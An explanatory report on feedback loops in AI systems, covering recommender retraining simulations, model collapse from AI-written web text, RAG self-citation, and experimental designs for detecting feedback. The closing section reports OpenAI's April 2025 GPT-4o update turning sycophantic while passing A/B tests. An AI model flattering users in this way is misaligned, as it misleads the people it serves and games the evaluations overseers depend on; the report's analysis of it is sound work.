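Some companies already have part of the necessary data. Athey and colleagues explain that many recommenders select candidates in a first stage that uses little compute and choose among them in a second stage that uses more, and that companies often log the candidates users never saw.

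### Simulating repeated retraining

Selection probabilities help to measure how people respond to one recommendation, but the feedback loop also involves retraining, which outside researchers can rarely observe, so many use simulations instead. Even simulations are uncommon in research on reducing bias. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy while updating the model, either in simulation or on live users. They cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining, which a single-round test would miss.

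Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation started with real Amazon purchases and covered two years of shopping, with the recommender retrained monthly. For each purchase, a customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose according to a formula. At higher adoption rates, each customer's purchases were spread more evenly across product categories, but total sales became more concentrated for most of the algorithms.

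*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, added music listening data from Last.fm and tracked each simulation month by month. Individual variety fell over time at every adoption rate. The researchers concluded that variety had seemed to increase in the earlier work only because it compared just the final results of different runs.

But the simulations included runs with an adoption rate of zero, in which no customer ever follows a recommendation. The recommender cannot have caused the fall in variety in those runs. The formula for independent choices is a more likely cause. It draws 40% of a customer's options from bestsellers and another 40% from the customer's own past purchases, so it contains reinforcing loops of its own.

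Comparing different adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's influence within the simulation. In that comparison, full adoption generally gave individuals more variety than no adoption, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon.

In these simulations, "variety" measures only how evenly people divide their consumption among the items they have already chosen, so someone who only ever played one artist would get a perfect score. On Last.fm, the SpectralCF algorithm made people's listening more even without leading them to new artists.

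The results varied considerably with the algorithm and dataset. The simulations measured inequality in total sales with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. But on Last.fm, the ItemKNN algorithm shifted attention towards less popular artists. A platform can therefore have a feedback loop without the usual concentration on popular items.

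Like the simulations of predictive policing, these show what a loop can do but not how strong it is on a real platform, because the researchers choose the adoption rate and the formula for independent choices. That formula leaves out factors such as price and brand loyalty. Simulations are also useful for testing a detection method, because the right answer is known.

Comparing adoption rates also mixes the direct effect of recommendations with the effect of retraining on the resulting data. To separate them, researchers could run each simulation twice at the same adoption rate, retraining the recommender in one run and leaving it unchanged in the other. Any consistent difference would come from the part of the loop in which user behavior changes the recommender.

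## Is AI-written text already changing the models trained on it?

AI-written text already makes up a sizeable share of the web pages from which companies build training sets, but it is much less certain that this text has changed the resulting models. A feedback loop requires one model's text to reach the web, survive filtering into a later training set, and alter what the next model writes. Large surveys show that AI text reaches the web, but most evidence that it alters later models comes from small experiments. Search provides a faster loop, because a chatbot can retrieve pages that draw on its own earlier answers without being retrained.

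### How repeated training loses variety

The theory of model collapse starts from a simple case. Someone draws n values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. They then draw n values from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. Each fit stands for a model trained only on the previous model's output.

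The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the result is slightly too low on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also drifts over those rounds, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Without that drift, values more than two original standard deviations from the centre would fall from 4.6% of the total to about 0.1%.

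A few runs that keep much more of their variance raise the average to 37%, but half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance. Ott (2025) proves in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that collapse happens with probability 1, not only on average, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use.

In language, rare words and facts are the equivalent of values far from the centre. If a fact appears three times on average in a training set, there is a 5% chance that the next set of the same size won't contain it. A model trained only on that set can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain.

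In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of this in language models. They found that indiscriminate training on generated content made the tails of the original distribution disappear, which they described as irreversible. They found the same effect in two simpler kinds of generative model.

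### Why the training regime matters

The loss depends heavily on what each new model learns from. For the bell curve, keeping some real data prevents most of it:

| Data for each new fit | Average share of the original variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 values from the last fit | 37% |
| 90 values from the last fit and 10 new real values | 95% |
| All earlier data, plus 100 values from the last fit | 98% |

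In the last row, only 1% of the final data set is real, yet the curve has lost almost nothing. Each round's sampling error matters less as the pool grows, so the losses shrink quickly and total less than 2% however long the process continues. The share of synthetic data alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model collapses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this kind of accumulation in generative models, and later papers disagree about what their result shows. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) says that keeping real data alongside synthetic data avoids collapse, while *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) says that it can slow collapse but not always prevent it. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of collapse. A small loss of variety that levels off, as in the table, counts as collapse if the word means any loss, but not if it means a loss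 that keeps growing.

Wang also cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a small fraction of synthetic data can trigger collapse. They assume that the synthetic fraction stays fixed as the data set grows, and by "collapse" they mean that more data stop improving the model, which could still be very good. Similarly, if 1% of the values in an average come from a source that is wrong by 10 units, the average is wrong by 0.1, and adding more data with the same mixture never removes the error.

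Other researchers change what goes into the training set. Myakala and colleagues, who reviewed this work, report that models can keep improving on generated data if each sample can be verified, and that theorists have worked out the best proportions for mixing real and synthetic data. These approaches require someone to check the samples or know which ones are synthetic. A company can check the answers to mathematics problems it generates, but it usually doesn't know who or what wrote the billions of web pages it downloads.

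Wang tested fixed mixtures by running 192 chains of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The more training text came from earlier models, the worse the later models became. In the worst-affected text, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 68% to 38%. Drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but made no difference when half of it was.

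Wang also treats contamination as an epidemic that passes from models to data and back. Its reproduction number, R₀, is the square root of the gain around that loop, and a value above 1 means contamination sustains itself. Wang's three scenarios give values from 1.10 to 6.63. Wang used the growth of AI text on the web to estimate how fast models contaminate data. But that growth would look the same if every model had learned only from human writing and more people had started using chatbots. Wang calls the scenarios illustrative, and they are not evidence that the real loop sustains itself.

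### How much of the web is AI-written?

The most direct measurements use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is a major source of training text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the archive. Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release and 10% of pages from July 2026.

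Many pages in a snapshot are years old, so the share of AI text is higher among new pages than the overall 10%. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 35%. However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code and that these are not a random subset of the web.

The share of flagged pages is not the share of AI-written pages, because detectors make two kinds of error. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human pages it flags. The flagged pages are a mixture of both:

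flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The share of pages that a detector flags as AI-written can be lower or higher than the true share. If a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 36% of pages, the true share is (0.36 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 41%. If it flags 10%, the true share is about 7%.

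Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, built this correction into a statistical model of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated false-alarm rates from snapshots taken before 2022, when almost no web text came from capable language models. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. An analyst who applied the English-only false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 73% to the bilingual pages would wrongly conclude that AI had written 35% of them.

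Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires pages known to be AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues had to use test collections instead of ordinary web pages. In collections it hadn't been trained on, Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully AI-written texts in English but only 36% in other languages. If newer models write text that is easier or harder to detect, the flagged share changes even when the amount of AI text does not. The true share then can't be identified from the flags alone, so the researchers had to assume that sensitivity on the web stays fairly close to its value in the tests.

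They also ran a second detector on pages containing English, but by their fitted model's estimate, it was hardly better than guessing on real web pages. The estimates therefore depend mostly on Open Pangram.

| Study | Pages covered | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, uncorrected | July 2026 | 35% |
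| Visokay and colleagues | English only, any age, corrected | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age, corrected | August 2026 | 24% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising, since both teams used the same archive and detector. Missed AI pages can't easily explain it, because with a false-alarm rate of 1%, Pew's detector would have had to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

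The teams also prepared the pages differently and chose different cutoffs for flagging them. Visokay and colleagues used only the main text of each page and excluded pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, which removed 42% of all captures. If the same proportion of English pages was removed and none of those contained AI text, including them would lower the 33% to about 19%. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes, so the English figure remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

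Both studies find that the share is growing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share across all languages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### How much survives filtering?

Companies remove duplicates and low-quality pages from web data before training on it, so a training set is not a random sample of the web. They can also combine snapshots from many years. Snapshots from before 2022 still exist, so companies don't have to replace old human text with new AI text. Training on the web can therefore resemble the case where data accumulates more than the chains in which each model trains only on the previous model's output.

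Filtering can raise or lower the AI-written share of training data. Suppose 24% of pages are AI-written. A filter that removes 80% of them and 5% of human pages leaves a training set that is 6% AI-written. A quality filter that selects for fluent prose, and so keeps AI pages twice as often as human ones, leaves a set that is 39% AI-written. Measuring this link requires the training set, or at least the filter, because a survey of the web only shows the AI share before filtering.

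The effect on models also depends on where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from important sites. In August 2026, AI text appeared on about 12% of pages in the best-connected group and 28% in the least connected. Poorly connected sites, many of them personal sites or run by small businesses and local organisations, accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. If a company filters its training data for well-connected sites, much of this text never reaches its models.

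Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to screen a collection of text before a model is trained on it. It measures the variety of words, how quickly the frequencies of rarer phrases fall off, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they find the text. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of known human text. In tests on text from kinds of generator not represented among the tool's own models, its AUC for ranking AI documents above human ones was between 0.82 and 0.96. After careful calibration, its false-alarm rates were 4% to 7%, close to the 5% target.

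These tests were very small, with 12 human and 12 generated documents in each group, and no generator had more than 135 million parameters. Text from a leading model could be much harder to detect this way. In another test, on artificial text designed to be repetitive, word variety alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the full score did.

More capable detectors exist. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories, all written or published after the models' training data ended. They did about as well on these as on other fiction, so their success doesn't depend on having seen the stories. But checking every page with such large models would be expensive, since an average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyse.

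Even a good detector of synthetic text doesn't measure whether that text does harm. Myakala and colleagues trained a small model on a collection that was 70% synthetic and included eight invented facts. The model learned nearly all the facts, which left little room for removing synthetic text to improve its recall. When the researchers removed the 75% of the collection that looked most synthetic, they also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell.

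A filter meant to protect rare content could also remove it on a larger scale. With the settings used in the study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram would have deleted more than a quarter of the bilingual pages that people wrote before 2022.

### Do later models differ because of it?

Newer language models generally outperform older ones, even though the web now contains much more AI text. This rules out a severe general collapse so far, but it doesn't rule out a loss of rare content, which better methods and more computing power could hide.

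Changes in web text are weak evidence about changes in models. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, measured how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another from 2013 to 2025. Similarity was already rising before the public had access to large language models. The researchers suggest that earlier AI tools for translation and editing caused this, but they did not test it, and changes in Wikipedia's rules or in the selection of articles could also have contributed. A rise after 2022 could therefore be part of the same trend. The study also compares only texts, so it can't show whether any model changed.

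A more informative comparison would train identical models on snapshots from different dates, with the same amount of text, filters and training method. A difference between a 2021 model and a 2026 model could still be intrinsic drift, since news, slang and the sites that allow crawlers all change. Adding versions of the 2026 data would help to separate the causes:

| Comparison between identical models | What could explain a difference |
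|---|---|
| 2021 snapshot and 2026 snapshot | AI text, or any other change in the web |
| 2026 snapshot with and without the pages a detector flags | AI text, or the topics and styles that are common on flagged pages |
| 2026 snapshot without flagged pages, and without an equal number of unflagged pages on the same topics | AI text, to the extent that the detector finds it |

Researchers would need to train several models on each data set, because two models trained on the same data also differ by chance. They should test for rare facts and unusual phrasing as well as average accuracy, since in theory rare content disappears first. They should also run the tests before a company fine-tunes the model to behave as an assistant, because fine-tuning alone can change a model's vocabulary. Fine-tuning might explain, for example, why newer versions of ChatGPT use "delve" less.

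This design would measure how AI text affects a model, but a closed loop also requires that the AI text in the training set came from earlier models in the loop. Any AI text meets that condition if the loop is defined as the whole industry. The condition is harder to show for a single company's models, because most detectors don't identify which model wrote a page.

### The faster loop through search

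Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone publishes an article based on a chatbot's answer, the chatbot can retrieve that article the next time someone asks the same question. The loop needs no retraining, so it could close as soon as a search engine lists the page.

Druck and Smith (2026), of the company Graphite Growth, simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the available pages. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles, and made those articles available in the next round.

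They used questions that ask for a list, such as the best restaurants in a city, and more open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. A list question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. An open question counted as collapsed when every pair of answers in a sample said essentially the same thing. The results for GPT-5.2 Chat on the same questions were:

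| Set-up | List questions collapsed at the end | Open questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The model's articles replace all the pages in every round | 88% | 91% |
| One article replaces one original page in every round | 88% | 95% |
| One article joins a pool in every round, and a search tool chooses what to retrieve | 77% | 75% |

At the start, 2% to 3% of these list questions and 21% to 32% of the open ones already met the definition of collapse. Across all models and set-ups, about 8% of simulations began in collapse and 79.6% (1,216 of 1,528) ended in it. In a control without any of the model's own articles, the answers did not collapse.

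One question was who the best Twitch streamers are. At first, some streamers appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all the answers or none. Repeated runs of the same question ended with different streamers, much as where patrols went in the urn model of predictive policing depended on early luck.

The simulations collapsed quickly because the models relied heavily on their own articles. In the round after the first article replaced an original page, GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own articles 39% of the time, other AI-written pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Its own articles answered the question more directly, but they still had an advantage of 26 percentage points after Druck and Smith adjusted for eight measures of quality. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing. They could not tell whether style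 or content was the cause, since an article that repeats the model's answer naturally matches what the model would generate next.

The simulations differ from real use in ways that probably make collapse more likely. Every article restated the model's answer to the same question, and nobody edited it. No people or other models published anything new. In the search set-up, a question that began with ten pages would end with about three quarters of its pages coming from the model. Two of the three set-ups also guaranteed that the model would see its own articles. Commercial systems may filter out near-duplicates or AI-written pages, but the simulations did not.

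Druck and Smith found evidence for one link in the feedback loop in real use. A detector classified 39% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 as at least partly AI-written, and 43% in June. These figures are not corrected for detector errors, and they don't show how many of the pages came from ChatGPT's own answers. Whether the pages came from the model itself matters because about 40% of the original pages for the list questions in the one-page set-up were also AI-written, yet only 3% of those questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were added.

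The company that runs a chatbot can more easily look for this loop, because it can compare the pages its chatbot cites with stored copies of earlier answers. When a page resembles an earlier answer, the company could check whether answers to that question become more alike after the page appears, compared with answers to similar questions that have no such page. The questions would have to be similarly popular, since popular questions attract more AI-written articles and may also have more settled answers.

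## What do experiments on the live system add?

An experiment on the live system can test a whole feedback loop at once. Engineers change some outputs at random and check whether the system's later outputs change too. Because the changes are random, a confounder cannot explain the result, and the engineers don't need to know which links in the loop carried the effect.

In large companies, a team often doesn't know whether other teams use its model's predictions. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, imagine a team whose classifier predicts whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the usual cost of an ad click. The team that serves ads hears about the scores and starts fetching more candidate ads for queries with high scores, and the first team may never learn of this. More ads then compete for those queries, which raises the cost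 of a click and therefore the classifier's next scores.

### Adding noise to predictions

To measure feedback as Wager and colleagues define it, engineers need to know what a model would have predicted if it had never published anything. Switching the model off for some items would reveal this directly, but other software may depend on the predictions, and it may be unclear how that software should behave without them. The researchers therefore leave the model running and add a small random number, ν, to each prediction before publishing it. If feedback is linear, the next prediction is:

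ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ + ν] = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + β(ŷₜ + ν)

Here β is the change in the next prediction for each unit of the published one, which makes it the loop gain. The noise is independent of everything else in the system, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback. It serves as an instrument for the published prediction. To estimate β, engineers regress the next prediction on the noise:

estimate of β = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν)

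standard error = σ / (σᵥ × √n)

In the second formula, σ is the natural standard deviation of the next predictions, σᵥ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and n is the number of items. If σ is 0.5, σᵥ is 0.1 and n is 100,000, the standard error is 0.5 / (0.1 × 316), or about 0.016.

To see where this number comes from, suppose engineers add 0.1 to a randomly chosen half of the scores and subtract 0.1 from the other half. If the gain β is 0.4, the next scores of the two halves differ by 0.08 on average. With 50,000 items in each half, that difference has a standard error of about 0.0032. Dividing both figures by 0.2, the gap between the two noise values, gives an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.016. An experiment of this size would clearly detect a gain of 0.4 but could not reliably distinguish a gain of 0.02 from chance. Halving the standard error requires four times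 as many items or noise twice as large.

An easier way to gain precision is to subtract the part of tomorrow's score that today's score predicts before running the regression. Today's score usually predicts tomorrow's fairly well. If the subtraction reduces the natural spread from 0.5 to 0.2, the standard error falls to about 0.006, as it would with six times as many items.

### Curves, jumps and blind spots

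Feedback is often not a straight line. An engine that promotes every result with a score above zero, for example, creates a jump at zero. Wager and colleagues replace βy with a curve, f(y), and estimate it in three steps:

1. Publish each prediction with noise, and record the raw prediction and the noise.
2. Estimate the average next prediction for items with the same raw prediction. This average includes ordinary trends as well as typical feedback.
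3. Subtract that average, and find the curve f that best explains the remainder from the difference between f(ŷₜ + ν) and its average over all the noise values that the item could have received.

A result with a raw score of −0.05 crosses the cutoff with noise of +0.1 but not with noise of −0.1, so comparing many such results shows the jump at the cutoff. Comparing results with scores near −3 shows the slope there, and the fitted curve joins these local comparisons.

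Because the method uses only differences, it cannot detect feedback that is the same at every score. If the engine put a badge on every scored result and the badge raised their click-through rates equally, the method would not detect the increase. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero by convention, so they recover the shape of the curve but not its height.

The method also assumes that the effect depends only on the latest published prediction, and that items don't affect one another. The second assumption is doubtful on a search page, where promoting one result pushes another down. The method further requires that other teams never see the raw scores, since the regression would miss any feedback that passes through those scores.

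Another limit is that Wager and colleagues treat the model's weights as fixed. If engineers retrain the model on the noisy system's data, the noise on one result slightly changes the new model's scores for every result, including those that received the opposite noise. A regression that compares results misses this shared change. Noise injection therefore suits the fast loop through live click-through rates better than the longer loop through retraining.

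Wager and colleagues ran a pilot study of the method on a classifier that a search engine was using, with feedback they simulated themselves. They took about 100,000 records from past logs, fitted the model on half, and used the other half to simulate feedback with about six rules they wrote. One kind of rule raised a feature of a result by a random amount in the next period if the feature was already high and the published score was above zero. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback. The rules violated the method's assumptions, which made the test harder, but the researchers made it easier by specifying where the method should look for a jump. The pilot is good evidence that noise can reveal feedback in realistic data, but it didn't test whether the search engine had a feedback loop of its own.

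More noise makes feedback easier to measure but predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items with a loop gain of 0.3, and used each week's estimate of the feedback to correct the next week's predictions. Noise of 0.7 worked well. With noise of 0.1, the early corrections were so imprecise that they hardly helped, and with noise of 1.3, the noise itself degraded the predictions too much.

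### Forcing predictions in a checkerboard pattern

In noise injection, researchers follow the same items from one period to the next. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for a different effect, in which predictions change the kinds of cases that arrive.

A lender could approve all applicants under 40 and reject everyone older for 1,000 applications, whatever their finances, then reverse the rule for the next 1,000 and keep alternating. If approvals attract similar people, the share of younger applicants will rise during the first trial and fall during the second. An ageing population would push the share in the same direction in both trials, so alternating the rule separates performative drift from intrinsic drift. Plotted by age and time, the approvals and rejections form a checkerboard.

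Within each trial, the test measures how the density of cases changed between the first 100 cases and the last 100, separately for where the forced predictions were correct and where they were wrong. After 100 trials, a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

In simulations without performative drift, the test raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, sometimes far more than the 1% implied by its significance threshold. The researchers consider this rate low, but it makes a single alarm weak evidence. The test also missed weak drift. In one set of simulations with self-correcting loops, it raised an alarm in 10% of runs without drift, 4% with the weakest drift, 50% with drift ten times as strong, and 100% with drift a hundred times as strong.

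A longer trial gives a loop more time to build up, but also leaves more time for an outside change to interrupt it. The detection rate fell sharply when sudden outside changes came more often than the trials alternated.

Running the test beside an ordinary model can also make feedback harder to detect. If the model has already shaped the population until it stops changing, there is no drift left to find. In the simulations, detection fell noticeably when a model of this kind handled just a quarter of the cases. Random predictions that caused no drift could make up three quarters of the cases before detection fell much. The researchers suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and then phasing in the model.

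All of these results come from artificial data or from real data sets to which the researchers added drift. The test failed at every strength of drift on a data set of credit card transactions, only 0.172% of which belonged to the rarer class.

### Assigning predictions by coin toss

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) use a simpler design to test whether predictions change their own outcomes. Their method, OPAB, randomly gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two groups' outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain. Random assignment makes it possible to identify the effect, which a log of deterministic predictions does not. A company can run the test while it is still collecting data, before it has trained a model.

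For the simplest case, in which the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, they give this number of cases per group:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The number 3.841 is the chi-squared value needed for significance at the 5% level. With outcome rates of 10% and 12%, the formula gives about 1,880 cases per group.

That number is too small for a reliable test. The formula treats both groups as producing exactly their expected outcomes, here 188 in one group and about 226 in the other, and that difference of 38 only just reaches significance. In a real experiment the difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 19, so about half the time it falls short of 38 and the test misses a real effect. Each group needs about 3,800 cases for an 80% chance of detection, the usual standard for planning an experiment,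 and about 5,100 for a 90% chance.

The sample size needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample size. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given sample size.

A negative result has a second possible explanation. Suppose a high-risk warning raises survival by 10 percentage points for half of the patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other half. Overall survival is then equal in the two groups OPAB compares, so the test detects no effect. The researchers acknowledge that when effects vary in this way, their test can show that predictions affect outcomes but cannot show that they don't.

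A case study used the Open Bandit data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of its page. Position was related to clicks in the data for men's items (p = 0.014) but not in the data for women's items (p = 0.87). Even for men's items the effect was tiny (phi, a measure similar to correlation, was 0.004), and the test detected it in only 52% of repeated samples of 100,000 records. The two p-values don't show that position matters more for men's items than for women's, which would require comparing the two effects directly.

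The "prediction" in this study is an item's position, and the outcome is a click. The random placement gives good evidence that position affects clicks. Showing a closed loop would also require evidence that the clicks changed where the shop later placed items, which the study did not examine.

### When both groups train the same model

Studying loops that run through retraining takes a larger experiment, in which different groups of users get different algorithms for long enough to affect the training data. The usual design is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current algorithm (the control) or a new one (the treatment). The company wants to compare what would happen if everyone got the new algorithm with what would happen if everyone kept the current one. But if both groups' clicks go into one training set, neither situation occurs during the test.

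*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a platform that ranks videos by how likely people are to finish them and how long they are expected to watch. Short videos do well on completion, and long videos do well on viewing time. Suppose an A/B test includes a new algorithm that gives more weight to viewing time and so recommends more long videos. The training data shared by both groups then contain more long videos, which changes the models' estimates for everyone. As a result, the control group gets different recommendations even though its ranking formula has stayed the same.

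Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They distinguish two kinds of feedback during a test. Each algorithm influences its own later data, which is part of what the company wants to measure. One algorithm can also influence the other's data, which would not happen if the company used only one of them, so a good experiment has to block this second kind.

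Researchers looked for this bias in a field experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The platform randomly assigned whole countries to a treatment that recommended recently published content more often. The more a control country's users had previously engaged with the same content as users in treated countries, the more their consumption of recent content rose during the experiment. Among treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference.

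This bias is evidence of a feedback loop. In the researchers' explanation, recommendations in treated countries changed what people there watched, which changed the shared training data, and the retrained system then recommended more recent content elsewhere. That would be a complete path from the system's output, through training, back to its output. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out that assigning whole countries also limits the other obvious explanation, that people shared videos with friends in the other group.

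The evidence is weaker because the platform randomised the treatment but not the amount of overlap between countries. Countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends, so a new hit could raise consumption in several of them at once. Brennan and colleagues accept that their comparison of consumption before and during the experiment is not fully rigorous. The published results are also about consumption, whereas a direct test would compare the recommendations themselves.

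A company could run that direct test with two control groups whose models use the same algorithm and the same amount of training data. One model would learn only from control users, and the other from a mix of control and treated users. A consistent difference between the two models' recommendations would show that the treated users' data had changed the system's later output.

### Four ways to train during a test

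The most obvious remedy for symbiosis bias is to train each group's model only on that group's data. Each model then learns from less data than it would after a full launch, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other. Brennan and colleagues note that this problem is worst when the groups differ in size. A company can limit it by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

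Companies can also divide the items, so that treated users see one half of the catalogue and control users see the other, but each algorithm then has fewer items to recommend. Assigning whole countries or other clusters keeps the data and the catalogue intact, but leaves fewer units to compare and lets some influence pass between clusters. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary A/B test sometimes overestimated by nearly a factor of ten how often people chose an item. All three alternatives reduced the bias, by amounts that depended on the algorithms.

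Si proposes keeping all the data and weighting each record according to an extra model's estimate of how likely it is to have come from the treatment group. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of what treated users see and 40% of what control users see. A record of a long video then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group. When training the treatment model, engineers give each long video a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and each short video a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Long videos make up half of the pooled data, so their weighted share is 0.5 × 1.2 = 60%, as it would be if everyone had the new algorithm. For the control model, engineers swap the two weights.

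Si compared four methods in simulated tests with 1.28 million users each, running each method 100 times. The table gives the results for one measure, the new algorithm's effect on the share of short videos. The last column comes from separate runs in which both groups used the same algorithm, so every significant difference was a false alarm.

| Training during the test | Average error (percentage points) | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) | False alarms |
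|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data for each group | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate data nearly removed the average error but produced false alarms in almost every run. The standard significance test treats users as independent, but with separate data each group has its own model, and chance differences between the two models affect everyone in a group. The results varied by 1.5 points from run to run, while the standard formula gave a standard error of only 0.1. On this measure, the number of independently trained models matters more than the number of users.

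Weighting has the same problem to a lesser degree, and Si calls for better ways to estimate the uncertainty. On other measures, such as viewing time, weighting's false alarm rate was much closer to the intended 5%. Brennan and colleagues say the weights may be hard to estimate on a real platform, though in Si's simulation they helped even when the extra model was only slightly better than guessing. When only 20% of users received the treatment, the average error with separate data grew to −1.9 points, about as large as with pooled data, but with weighting it was 0.2 points.

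### When the worse algorithm wins

A company may not mind if a test overstates an improvement, as long as the company still picks the right algorithm. Li and colleagues asked when shared data would lead it to pick the wrong one. They studied bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and observing the results, and which have to balance exploring uncertain options against exploiting the one that looks best so far.

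In their example, a platform recommends two cleaning companies: A, which satisfies 50% of customers, and B, which satisfies 60%. A greedy algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the better average rating. There is a 20% chance that A's first customer is satisfied and B's is not. B's average is then zero while A's always stays above zero, so the algorithm never recommends B again. Over 10,000 customers, about 1,000 fewer are satisfied than if the platform had always recommended B. Averaged across all possible starts, the loss is at least 200 satisfied customers.

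A second algorithm chooses at random 5% of the time and otherwise recommends the company with the better average. Once it has learned that B is better, these random choices reduce the number of satisfied customers by only about 25 per 10,000. When each algorithm works alone, this one is clearly better.

In an A/B test where a greedy algorithm shares ratings with one that explores, the greedy algorithm soon learns from the other's ratings that option B is better. It then recommends B every time, while the exploring algorithm still sometimes recommends the worse option. The greedy algorithm wins the test, but if the company launches it for everyone, it no longer gets the exploration data that helped it win.

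Li and colleagues proved that this reversal happens when a greedy algorithm shares data with either of two standard types of exploring algorithm. If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still identifies the better one, because the worse algorithm's own experiments lower its performance even when data is shared. Li and colleagues expect the same pattern more generally, although real recommenders are more complex than these bandits.

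They also propose a warning sign to watch for when a company launches a new algorithm, which usually happens gradually. If the average result for all users gets worse as more of them receive the apparent winner, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. This check works only if other conditions are stable, since a seasonal fall in demand during the launch would look the same.

Alternating the whole platform between the two algorithms would keep them from running at the same time. But a customer may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other, and demand may change between periods, so this design has biases of its own.

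### What OpenAI's tests missed

A test can also fail because it measures what the model learned to maximise. This appears to have happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checked the update with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and A/B tests on a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the positive results.

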